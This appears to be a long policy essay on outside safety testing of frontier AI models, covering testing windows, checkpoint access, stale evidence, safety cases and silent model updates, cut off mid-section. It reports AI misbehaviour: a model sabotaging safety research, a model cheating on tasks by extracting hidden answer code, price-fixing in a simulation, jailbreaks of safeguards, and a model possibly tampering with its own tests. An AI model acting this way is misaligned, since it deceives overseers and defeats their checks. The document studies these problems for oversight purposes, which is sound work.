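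Some testers also told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The table doesn't show whether this is a general trend, because the evaluators and kinds of test differ between rows. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week to three during 2025 and then fell to two. METR's 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives no duration.

For many models, developers did not disclose how long outside testing lasted, and a developer that allowed only two days has little reason to disclose it. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which could mean that none took place or that nobody described it. There is also no public count of refusals. System cards do not list evaluators who asked for access and never received it, so the table covers only evaluators who were given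 access.

Outside testing may finish before a model's public release but after its developer has begun using it internally. OpenAI's outside testers finished their work on GPT-5 after the company had deployed the model widely among its own staff. xAI reported that its outside tests of Grok 4 were complete before wide internal deployment.

### Early versions and final versions

OpenAI gave GPT-5's assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, and METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic gave more mixed access to the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to its *System Card* (2026) for the two, UK AISI measured hacking ability on early checkpoints but tested the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Biology experts mostly used an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic expected that version's dangerous abilities to be broadly similar to those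 of the final Mythos 5 but did not compare the two directly.

To see what can go unexamined, suppose that a developer gives an evaluator an early version with its safeguards removed. The evaluator spends three weeks on it and finds that it can't break into a simulated company network. The developer then trains the model for another fortnight, adds filters and standing instructions, and launches it. The evaluator's report does not cover:

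- Abilities the model gained in the last fortnight of training. With GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had improved in some of the respects that had limited the earlier ones.
- Changes in how the model tends to behave. UK AISI gave a pre-release checkpoint of Mythos 5 a history in which it had already begun to sabotage safety research, and it continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 1% or 2% for three earlier models. Further training could raise or lower such a figure, and only a new run would reveal it.
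- The filters, which the evaluator never saw. Even testers who have seen an earlier version must do more work. The company Trajectory Labs had a jailbreak that worked against an early form of the Fable 5 safeguards, and it needed five days to adapt it to the launch configuration.
- The standing instructions and other parts of the product. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.9% of harmful requests without standing instructions and to 98.5% with those of the Claude website.
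- Anything that three weeks was too short to test, even on the early version. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build custom software for the model to work through, or repeat runs that failed. The model's failure to break into the network may therefore mean only that the standard tests did not bring the ability out.

A dangerous ability found in an early version of a model would probably still be there at launch, since developers generally train their models to become more capable. Finding no such ability in the early version is weaker evidence about the final one. With a few days of access to the final version, evaluators could repeat their existing tests, which takes much less time than designing them. Developers therefore have good reason to supply both versions, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, even when they can't move the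 launch date.

### Removed safeguards and supporting information

OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that they had given outside evaluators a helpful-only or base model, meaning one without training to refuse harmful requests. Google only switched off the safety filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a model can still refuse because of its training, so it was harder for Google's evaluators to tell whether the model was refusing a task or unable to do it. Anthropic supplies versions with refusal training, without it, or both, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also gave UK AISI non-public access to the probabilities Mythos 5 assigned to certain words, which UK AISI used to make its tests harder for the model to recognise as tests.

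For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version alongside the final one, the model's raw chain of thought, instructions for setting up the software through which the model acts, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. This access was generous by 2023 standards, but METR still could not produce a reliable measurement. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs for the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) when it left out the affected attempts.

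METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but it still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR also ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. It again relied partly on the developer, Anthropic, which provided "a small amount of additional evidence." METR said a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information.

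Both conclusions therefore relied partly on the developer's own information. OpenAI says it has given assessors selected results from its internal tests. Charnock and colleagues note that, for GPT-5, the company also assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Such an assurance is useful if true, but an evaluator cannot check it without the underlying results.

Developers also differ in what they let evaluators publish. Anthropic and xAI allow them to publish after a company review, which may remove some material. OpenAI requires prior approval, except for tests that evaluators run independently on the released model. Z.ai reported that its evaluators need no approval once a model is released. Outside evaluators have the least control over the result at Google, where they hand over their data and analyses, and Google's own experts rate the severity of the harms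 and write the reports.

### Restricted release

In a restricted release, a developer makes a model available only to users it has approved. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 this way in June 2026, it told the US government which partners were taking part, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). A restricted release can give approved evaluators extra time. OpenAI reported that expert organisations and partners tested the model's defences during the preview and helped to strengthen them before the wider launch. OpenAI decided on general release without findings from academics with ordinary paid accounts, who could not start testing until after that decision.

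Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show that evaluators can be unable to test a model's abilities even when the underlying model is on public sale. Anyone with an account could query the model in its Fable 5 form. But when Fable 5's filters detected a hacking request, the Claude apps passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the API blocked it by default. In one benchmark of browser attacks, 407 of 410 attempts triggered the filters. An evaluator who tried to measure hacking ability through the public product would have obtained roughly Opus 4.8's score, or no score. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

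Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before launch. It could have bought access to Fable 5.1 like anyone else, but with the filters on. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to fix safeguards before launch.

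Limiting access to approved users is a reasonable way to keep a capable hacking tool from criminals. It also lets the developer, sometimes together with a government, choose who can check its claims about the unfiltered model. Developers could reduce this problem by approving independent evaluators on the same terms as commercial partners, and some evaluators do get access this way.

### Why access is short, and what evaluators risk by complaining

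Charnock and colleagues write that developers limit access to protect security and secrecy, save staff time and meet launch dates. Security is a better reason to limit what evaluators can see than how long they have, because a month of prompting a model through a capped connection probably exposes fewer secrets than a day with access to its internal signals. Each extra week does take more staff time, because employees have to oversee the evaluators. The paper suggests appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard protocols, so that negotiating terms takes less time.

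Neither measure reduces the disadvantage of launching a month after a competitor, so launch dates are probably the main cause of short testing windows. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before it launched, and the compilation quotes Anthropic describing the outside testing as "fairly short notice". But if xAI's answer about Grok 4 is accurate, a frontier company can allow more than five weeks.

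Evaluators have little power to insist on more time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Chan attributed both short testing windows and limited connections to this. An evaluator who publicly complains about getting three days with a model may get no access to the next one. Evaluators who refuse payment still depend on the companies. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but it accepts access and free use of models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it could not test an unreleased model without that access.

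It is hard to tell how far this dependence affects what evaluators report. They publish unwelcome findings, sometimes in the developer's own documents. According to UK AISI's account in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, the institute found a jailbreak for single hacking questions within a few hours and extended it to some multi-step attacks after about two more days. The institute called these interim results from "a compressed testing window", and it was still testing the model at launch. The system card also reports that Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price-fixing in a business simulation run by Andon Labs. But Chan also worries that evaluators may decide not to ask for more time or may soften their criticisms, and published reports would not show this.

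METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, like its earlier one on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, begins with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR still supported the arrangement because it let both sides try out methods of outside evaluation without the friction of formal oversight.

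## Why a safety claim weakens when nobody outside can check it

A test result describes one snapshot, under the conditions of the test, on the date of the test. Developers usually cite it for much longer. Suppose a company claims in September that its model can't break into a well-defended network, and its evidence is an outside test from March. The claim then depends on several further assumptions:

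1. The company is still running the model that the evaluator tested.
2. The safeguards around the model, such as filters and standing instructions, are at least as strong as in March.
3. The model has no new tools or permissions.
4. People use it for the same kinds of work and supervise it as closely.
5. Nobody has found a better way to draw out what the model can do.

An evaluator with access can check most of this, and can test again to see whether newer methods draw out more ability. During an access gap, only the developer can do either. The March result is still true of the March snapshot, and the September claim may also be true, but outsiders no longer have a good reason to infer the September claim from the March result.

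*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) describes this partly as a problem of grammar. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" is a dated observation, whereas "large language models achieve 68%" is a claim about a changing group of systems. Of the 40 studies of AI models Iacono examined, only seven identified the exact version tested, and only three clearly reran any tests on a successor. Iacono picked the studies by hand, so these figures don't show how common the problem is. But readers of the 33 studies that didn't identify the exact version could not have checked whether it was still in use.

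### How the assumptions fail

The assumption that the model stays the same is weakest for systems that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a product on sale tends to change in recognisable versions, partly because customers need it to keep working with their own software. Without that need for compatibility, staff can train an internal system further on the company's code, connect it to other models, and copy it into variants that then develop separately.

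Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and changes every day in February. By March its abilities may be substantially different, even though the company considered each change too small to report. Twenty updates that each multiply a model's success rate at some task by 1.02 would raise that rate by almost 50% in total. Users, researchers and journalists would probably notice some of this in a public product, but they can't observe an internal one, so regulators learn only what the company chooses or is obliged to disclose.

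Public products also change without notice, as outside researchers have measured. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) uses its title term for cases in which users can't understand why a new version answers the same question differently. People learn from experience when to trust a system, and may keep relying on that experience after an update has made it out of date. The paper adds that EU law permits many such updates without a new assessment, because the system still meets its requirements.

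That work is about professionals such as doctors, but evaluators of frontier models have a similar problem. If a model refused a request in March and answers it in September, an outside evaluator can't tell whether the developer retrained the model, loosened a filter or began sending such requests to a different model. The evaluator needs to repeat the March measurements of the model's underlying ability if the developer retrained it, but not if only the filter changed.

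New tools can affect a safety claim as much as new training. A model that could only suggest code in March may be able to run it on the company's servers by September. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) contrast this kind of change with aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification. They also point out that many organisations build on another company's model and don't control when it changes. Such an organisation can lose the basis for its safety claim without changing anything itself.

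Users change too. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) gives the example of insurance underwriters who rely on a recommendation system for ten years and stop exercising the independent judgement that the insurer first evaluated the system against. This could happen even if the software stayed the same. A safety claim that depends on people catching the system's mistakes becomes weaker as they get out of practice.

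### Safety cases and stale evidence

Some developers have begun to present their safety claims as safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unacceptable risk in the setting where people will use it. It has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the arguments hold. British nuclear engineers formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

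*Safety Cases* (2024), an early paper on applying the method to AI, sorts the arguments into four types. They become outdated for different reasons:

- Inability: the model isn't capable of causing the harm. More training, new tools or better prompting can undermine this.
- Control: the model might be capable, but safeguards would stop it. This fails if the developer weakens a filter or the staff who review the model's work become less careful.
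- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm but wouldn't. Retraining can change how a model tends to behave.
- Deference: a trusted AI adviser judges the system to be safe. The argument then depends on evidence about the adviser, which can also go out of date.

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a step in a safety argument. "The tested version is no longer the one in use" is a defeater for almost any test result. Someone has to answer it before the conclusion follows, even though it doesn't prove that the system is dangerous. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, describe how developers traditionally go through the safety case by hand, checking whether each piece of evidence still supports the claims that rest on it, whether there are new safety requirements, and whether the logic still holds.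 An outsider who doesn't know what changed can't do this review.

In its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument but found its expiry conditions too vague. The case covered "immediate successors" within four months, with no measurable limit on how much a successor could differ. DeepMind used a similar rule in the model card. If a model stayed below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, the company assumed that models developed before the next regular test would stay below it too.

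That assumption is reasonable if abilities change slowly between tests. But Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind was working throughout the period to improve some of the abilities its safety case said were missing. Planning, creativity and an understanding of what other people believe improve a product but also make a model more capable of scheming. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. They were unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or intended it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard.

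The review also took a long time compared with the period it concerned. Six people worked on it for about a day a week over three months. If they had started on the day DeepMind published the case, they would have finished with about one of the four months left.

Barrett and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 to show what an unchecked change can do. A faulty configuration update to a widely used security product crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the underlying product had passed validation. They also warn that tests for stealth stay useful only for a limited time, because a sufficiently stealthy model would pass them. Repeating an old test on a much more capable model may therefore give the same reassuring score but weaker evidence of safety.

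One remedy is to write an expiry condition into the safety case. Buhl and colleagues sketch, as an illustration only, a case whose safety margin covers a year of expected improvements in prompting and in scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through a task), plus a limited amount of further training. The developer must prepare a new case once either allowance runs out. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. During an access gap, either proposal works only if someone tells outsiders that a condition has failed.

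Feakins and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than expiry dates. In other industries, engineers maintain a safety case from early design until they retire the system. AI safety cases have mostly been about the decision to release a model, so the developer may have little reason to reopen one after launch.

### How quickly unchecked changes build up

Srivastava and Sah try to describe mathematically how evidence ages. They treat confidence in a decision, such as keeping a model on sale, as a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the available evidence. The decision is justified only while confidence stays above a threshold, which is higher for more dangerous systems. As an illustration, they let confidence decline exponentially as C × exp(-λt), where C is the confidence when the evidence was new, t is the time since then and λ is the rate of decay. They did not measure λ for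 any system, and they acknowledge that real declines are often sudden.

The formula also has confidence fall to zero, while elsewhere in the paper it returns to the level it would have with no evidence at all. Returning to that level makes more sense, because when a test goes out of date, a reader should go back to what she believed before the test. She needs some further reason to become more pessimistic than that.

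In a simple illustrative model, changes to an AI system that are big enough to affect a safety claim occur at random, at an assumed average rate of r per month. The chance that none has occurred T months after a check is then exp(-rT).

Now suppose that an evaluator checks the system every T months, and that each check brings the evidence fully up to date. At a time t after a check, the probability that the system has changed is 1 - exp(-rt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time that the system spends in a changed and unchecked state:

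1 - (1 - exp(-rT)) / (rT)

With one material change every two months on average, r is 0.5 and the results are as follows.

| Time between checks | Chance of no material change before the next check | Share of time changed and unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 61% | 21% |
| Three months | 22% | 48% |
| One year | 0.2% | 83% |

Even with monthly checks, the system runs with unchecked changes a fifth of the time. To cut that to 10%, the evaluator would have to check about every 13 days. But a full evaluation lasting the EU code's 20 business days takes longer than that, and at this rate of change there is a 37% chance that the system changes materially before the evaluation ends. Full evaluations at fixed intervals are therefore too slow for a system that changes this often. An evaluator could instead repeat a short set of standard tests more frequently and run full evaluations only after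 event triggers, which are changes or incidents agreed in advance that require the developer to make a disclosure or undergo re-evaluation.

The model assumes that updates arrive at a steady rate, but real ones cluster around launches. Many updates also make a system safer, so 83% is not the share of time that the system is dangerous. The model counts only material changes and so misses small ones that add up, which is the problem that most concerns Kwon and Casper. It also assumes that checks are instant and never miss anything, that evidence about an unchanged system doesn't age, and that developers ignore the inspection schedule when deciding when to make changes.

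### Missing evidence and evidence of a flaw

Whether an evaluator's loss of access suggests that the developer has something to hide depends on why access ended. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the reason matters.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new models, 100 (10%) have a serious flaw. Developers withhold access to 60% of the flawed models and 20% of the sound ones. They may withhold access to a sound model because they fear leaks or are short of staff. Of the 240 models withheld, 60 are flawed, so the probability of a serious flaw rises from 10% to 25% when a developer withholds access. When a developer grants access, it falls to about 5% before anyone has run a test.

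Now suppose that a government bans outside testing for reasons unrelated to any flaw. The ban affects flawed and sound models equally, so the probability that a model has a serious flaw stays at 10%. But the public loses the information that testing would have provided. If a test would have caught 80% of serious flaws and raised no false alarms, a model that passed would have had only about a 2% chance of a serious flaw, and a model that failed would have been known to have one. Under the ban, people must make decisions about the model while that chance is still 10%.

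Outsiders often can't tell whether a government or the developer blocked a test. In an invented example, a ban covers 30% of models at random and developers decide about the rest as before. Someone who knows only that testers had no access should then put the probability of a serious flaw at about 15%. A developer with a sound model has good reason to say that a government blocked the test, and preferably to get the government to confirm it. The same reasoning applies to the cases of 2026. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from all foreign organisations and gave similar American ones access, so UK AISI's exclusion was weak evidence that the company was hiding a flaw.

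An economic argument about voluntary disclosure seems to make compulsory access unnecessary. When sellers with excellent products disclose their quality, buyers assume that the silent sellers are worse than average. The best of the silent sellers then gain by disclosing too, and this continues until only the worst stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. It happens only if disclosure is cheap and believable, and if buyers know that the seller has something to disclose and draw the right conclusion from silence.

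Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Granting access takes staff time and may expose secrets, and a willing developer may find no evaluator free. Developers therefore leave sound models untested too, which makes flawed ones harder to identify. If access became routine and only 5% of sound models went untested, with the rate for flawed models still at 60%, a refusal would raise the probability of a serious flaw to 57%. Making access less burdensome and more standard would therefore make each remaining refusal more informative, even without a law.

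*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes one approach to disclosure in which the public learns nothing about an outside review, not even that it happened. This protects sensitive information, but if it were common, people could not tell an untested model from one that had done badly in a confidential review.

Predictable inspections raise a related problem, which game theorists study as inspection games. If a developer knows that the next check is in December, it can make a risky change in January and reverse it in November, leaving the system changed and unchecked for most of the year, regardless of what the random model above predicts. A test before release is the most predictable inspection, since the developer chooses the date and supplies the model. This can distort the results even without bad faith, because staff who know that an evaluator is coming will naturally fix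 what they expect her to look at.

Unannounced checks partly address this problem. Suppose a risky change gains the developer g for each month it goes unnoticed, the developer loses L if an evaluator catches it, and a check happens in any given month with probability p. The change is worth making only if (1 - p) × g is greater than p × L, so the incentive disappears once p reaches g / (g + L). If the loss from being caught is nine times a month's gain, a 10% chance of a check each month is enough. That averages just over one check a year, about as many as an annual schedule, but deters the developer much more. However, surprise checks work only if evaluators have standing access and the developer loses something when caught. Evaluators who need an invitation for each new model can't ensure either condition.

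### How nuclear inspectors treat lost "continuity of knowledge"

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with interrupted access for much longer than AI evaluators. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects declared nuclear material and, between visits, relies on seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved the material. If the gap in this record is too long, the agency reports a loss of "continuity of knowledge". Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* explains that this means inspectors can no longer verify the movement, storage or condition of the material.

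The IAEA lost continuity of knowledge over enriched uranium at Iranian nuclear sites after Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. By the agency's account, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should normally verify such material every month. Associated Press' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* describes a November 2025 report in which the IAEA told member states about the loss. The agency also asked for a "special report" on where the material was and what condition the sites were in. Iran's safeguards agreement requires such a report after events such as attacks.

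By late February 2026 the UN nuclear watchdog could not establish the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's stockpile of enriched material, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran stored enriched material. The agency also saw activity at two enrichment sites, but without access it could not confirm what the activity was for. AI evaluators who have only the public version of a product are in a similar position, because they can see that something has changed but can't establish what the change means.

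The IAEA continued to cite 440.9 kilograms as the last known size of Iran's stockpile, but no longer vouched that the figure was current. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but added that this did not mean Iran had a weapon.

The IAEA treated the refusal of access as a separate matter. Shafaq News' *IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after US-Israeli strikes* reported that in June 2026 the agency called the lack of access a matter of "proliferation concern and of compliance" with Iran's safeguards agreement. Arete News' *Iran nuclear dispute returns to Security Council on verification gap* (2026) reported that Iran maintained the war had made inspections impossible. In terms of the Bayes example, the lack of access probably reflected both an external obstacle and a choice. Bombing does make a site hard to inspect,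 but Iran had also suspended cooperation and made any further cooperation depend on a decision by its national security council. It did let inspectors into nearly all the undamaged sites at least once.

In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the exact location of a site in Isfahan or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Shafaq News describes a declared enrichment plant near Isfahan that inspectors had never been allowed to enter. Inspectors who lose track of a stockpile can still compare a later measurement with an earlier one, but they have no earlier measurement for a plant they have never seen. The same is true of an AI model that no outsider tested before an access gap began.

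The comparison with AI has limits. Uranium doesn't increase by itself, so inspectors who regain access can weigh what is there and compare it with the old total. A developer can copy a model's weights perfectly or train them into something much more capable, so AI evaluators have no equivalent total to check. One advantage they do have is that a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, can show whether two sets of weights are identical, provided that someone trustworthy computes it on the weights actually in use. The legal positions also differ. Iran has a treaty obligation to admit inspectors, so the IAEA can describe a refusal as a breach, while most AI evaluators get access only by invitation.

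### If the weights never change

A developer might object that most of this doesn't apply if it freezes a model's weights. A dated snapshot with the same filters, instructions and tools should perform the same way in September as it did in March, so an evaluator would learn nothing by repeating the test.

The objection is partly right, because freezing the weights removes one major source of change and preserves any finding that the model can do something dangerous. If the March snapshot could break into a network, so can the identical September one. In the interval model with yearly checks, if freezing eliminated four-fifths of material changes, the system would spend 42% of the time changed and unchecked, down from 83%. The remaining changes would come from filters, instructions, tools and permissions, which a developer can alter without touching the weights.

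A finding that the model can't do something is less durable, because someone may later find a better prompt, build better scaffolding or let the model work on the problem for longer. Buhl and colleagues therefore include a year of such improvements in their safety margin. Findings about safeguards can also go out of date. A filter that withstood every known jailbreak in March can fail in September against one invented in July, even if neither the filter nor the model has changed.

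A frozen model can also become safer over time. Software companies fix the flaws it could exploit, and newer models may be more useful to attackers, so the older model adds less to the existing danger. A year of use by millions of people without a serious incident is further evidence of safety, though it is better evidence about everyday mistakes than about rare, deliberate misuse. A test's age is therefore a reason to recheck its assumptions rather than to discount its result by a fixed amount.

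Outsiders also have to know that the weights are frozen. Without a chain of custody, they have to trust the developer on this too. Open-weight models avoid this problem.

### Whether a company's own testing can fill the gap

The developer still has access when outsiders lose it. It can test every update before release and read logs that outside evaluators don't see. If it does this well, its staff may know more about the system during an access gap than an outside team could have learned in three weeks. A developer that stopped testing because outsiders had lost access would make matters worse.

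Tests of the finished model may also deserve less weight. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and that test flights are only one part of the evidence. By that reasoning, good evidence about how a company controls changes to its model may stay useful longer than any single test score. If an outsider confirmed in March that the company tests each update and can block a bad one, that gives some support to a safety claim about the September version, which no outsider has seen.

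It is hard to know how much a company's own assurance is worth. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 models are flawed. If every company with a sound model truthfully reports finding no serious flaw, the value of a clean report depends on how often the other companies report theirs. If they catch and report 80% of serious flaws, a clean report lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 2%, just as the outside test did. If they miss or play down half of them, the probability falls only to about 5%, and if they never report a flaw, it stays at 10%. Companies in all three cases could publish the same statement, so outsiders need some other way to find out which kind of company they are dealing with.

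Barrett and colleagues give several reasons why internal oversight may weaken during a gap, even in a company that means well. Reviewers come to trust a system that usually works and check it less closely. The system may produce more than they can read, and managers may relax permissions to save time. An internal model could also tamper with the tests that measure it, since those tests are software on the company's network. None of this has to happen, but staff may be slow to notice it because the change is gradual and they share one another's assumptions.

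Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and observe the same 94% accuracy. One introduced the model through a randomised trial, logs every case in which a doctor overrules it, and keeps records that an independent reviewer can inspect. The other has only the accuracy figure. Although the model performs equally well in both, only the first hospital can justify a confident decision to keep using it.

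When outside evaluators temporarily lose access, a developer can preserve evidence for them to check later. It can record the hash of each version it deploys, keep every test result (including the bad ones), and store its logs where nobody can edit them unnoticed. An evaluator who returns after six weeks could then reconstruct much of what happened and, if the developer has kept the old snapshots, repeat a sample of the tests. The public would still be relying on the company's word during those six weeks, but the company would know that someone was going to check it.

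This works best when the gap is short, the snapshot is frozen and outsiders examined the company's testing before they lost access. If the company has trained a much more capable model in the meantime, records of careful internal testing are still useful, but outsiders have no evidence that the tests would catch a flaw in the new model. An evaluator who gets access later can find such a flaw, but by then people may have been using the model for months.

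## What outsiders can verify after release

Public access to a released model is rarely enough to confirm its developer's published safety results. Suppose a company reports that its model refused 98% of harmful requests. A month later, a researcher tries similar requests and the model refuses only 90%. The product may have changed since the company's test, the company may have tested a version it never released, or the researcher's requests may have been harder.

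If the current product scored 98%, an outside evaluator would know that it does well on her requests, but still not that it contains the model the company tested. This matters for the results she can't repeat, such as how well the model could plan a cyberattack with its safeguards off. To apply those results to the product, she needs a chain of custody linking it to the tested model.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

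*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) looked for such a chain at nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also examined seven cloud services, including Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, that host models for paying customers.

Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics including version names, change logs, retirement policies and the link between safety evaluations and products. Four more questions apply only to hosts. The researchers used only evidence that any outsider could see: public documents, terms of service, ordinary API responses and archived web pages up to a year old. One rater did all the scoring, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, supported each score. Where all nine companies scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for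 counterexamples. No second rater scored the companies independently, so it is unclear how often another rater would have disagreed.

The companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Cohere and AI21 could earn only 35 points because they have no comparable chatbot. Adjusting for this raises the average to 45% and puts Cohere narrowly ahead of OpenAI. The totals are less informative than the individual answers, because a company can earn points for a well-organised change log and still give outsiders no way to match a safety report to a product.

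| What an outsider could find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Versions or dates in model names | 9 of 9 |
| A public change log or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented way to request one exact version | 5 of 9 |
| Terms that permit outside benchmarking | 3 of 9 |
| A list showing which version each general name currently means | 2 of 9 |
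| Safety-relevant changes marked in the change log | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to trace a served response to the evaluation of that version | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies publish a good deal about safety but don't link the published results to the product. OpenAI's 40-page system card for GPT-5, for example, gives detailed safety scores for systems it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers can request a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores, so an auditor who queries the dated one can't tell whether she is testing the same system. She also can't work out which revision of OpenAI's usage policies governed the tested version, because the policies apply to the whole service.

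Anthropic came closest to linking its evaluation results to the model it released. It gives recent models fixed identifiers, and according to its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions with safeguards removed. That is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but the figures may not describe the released model. Outsiders also have to trust the version name returned with each API response, because Anthropic offers no way to check the weights, standing instructions or filters behind it.

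All nine companies may be serving exactly the models they tested. Abraham and Bucknall state that a low score reflects missing disclosure and is not evidence of misconduct. Because no company provides a complete link between the model it tested and the one it serves, outsiders can't use the absence of that link to tell careful companies from careless ones.

### Names that stay the same while the model changes

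DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Its release notes list ten releases under that name over nineteen months. If a safety report identifies the tested model only as "deepseek-chat", its results could belong to any of the ten. DeepSeek documented these changes, so they weren't strictly silent updates, but customers who didn't read the notes would have received each new model without changing their code. Google and Anthropic also offer aliases, which are general names that move to newer versions over time.

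A version number in a model's name does not guarantee that requests reach that version. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) cites a change log entry of 8 October 2026 in which Google announced that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now go to gemini-3.8-flash. Google had released the older model only eight weeks earlier. The model's responses don't reveal the switch.

Dated snapshot names are more dependable. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, a September 2026 study of measurements made through shared APIs, found that when a dated snapshot is requested, the model name returned with each response stays the same. It therefore recommends that auditors record the returned name for every call, which will at least give them evidence of any change that the company labels.

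A model's behaviour can change even when its dated version name stays the same. Facchini asked models to act as venture capital investors and decide how much to put into a startup, varying the founder's name and university but not the pitch. In September 2025, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 gave graduates of elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders. A year later, with identical prompts and 5,400 calls on each occasion, the difference was about €13,000. Five weeks after that, the difference was about the same.

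A refusal rate could shift in the same way, though this wasn't a safety test. The cause is uncertain. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter an unchanged model's output, but no document shows that such a change caused this result. Facchini also didn't record the version name returned in 2025, so the evidence for which version the first run tested is the code that made the requests.

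Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found big differences between versions in how they handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models. Statistical methods can now detect some changes from a model's answers alone, but an outsider who detects one still doesn't know whether the original version matched the safety report.

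Companies' promises about fixed versions are limited too. Facchini analysed documents from five model companies and one host, and four of the six offer fixed version names. Only Anthropic promises without qualification that the model behind the name won't change, but its promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter, so only the tests of its safeguards needed repeating.

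Outsiders have a similar problem with companies' safety frameworks, which set out what companies will test and when they will hold a model back. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that companies' accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64% of material changes, or 30% on a more lenient count.

### One model in several products

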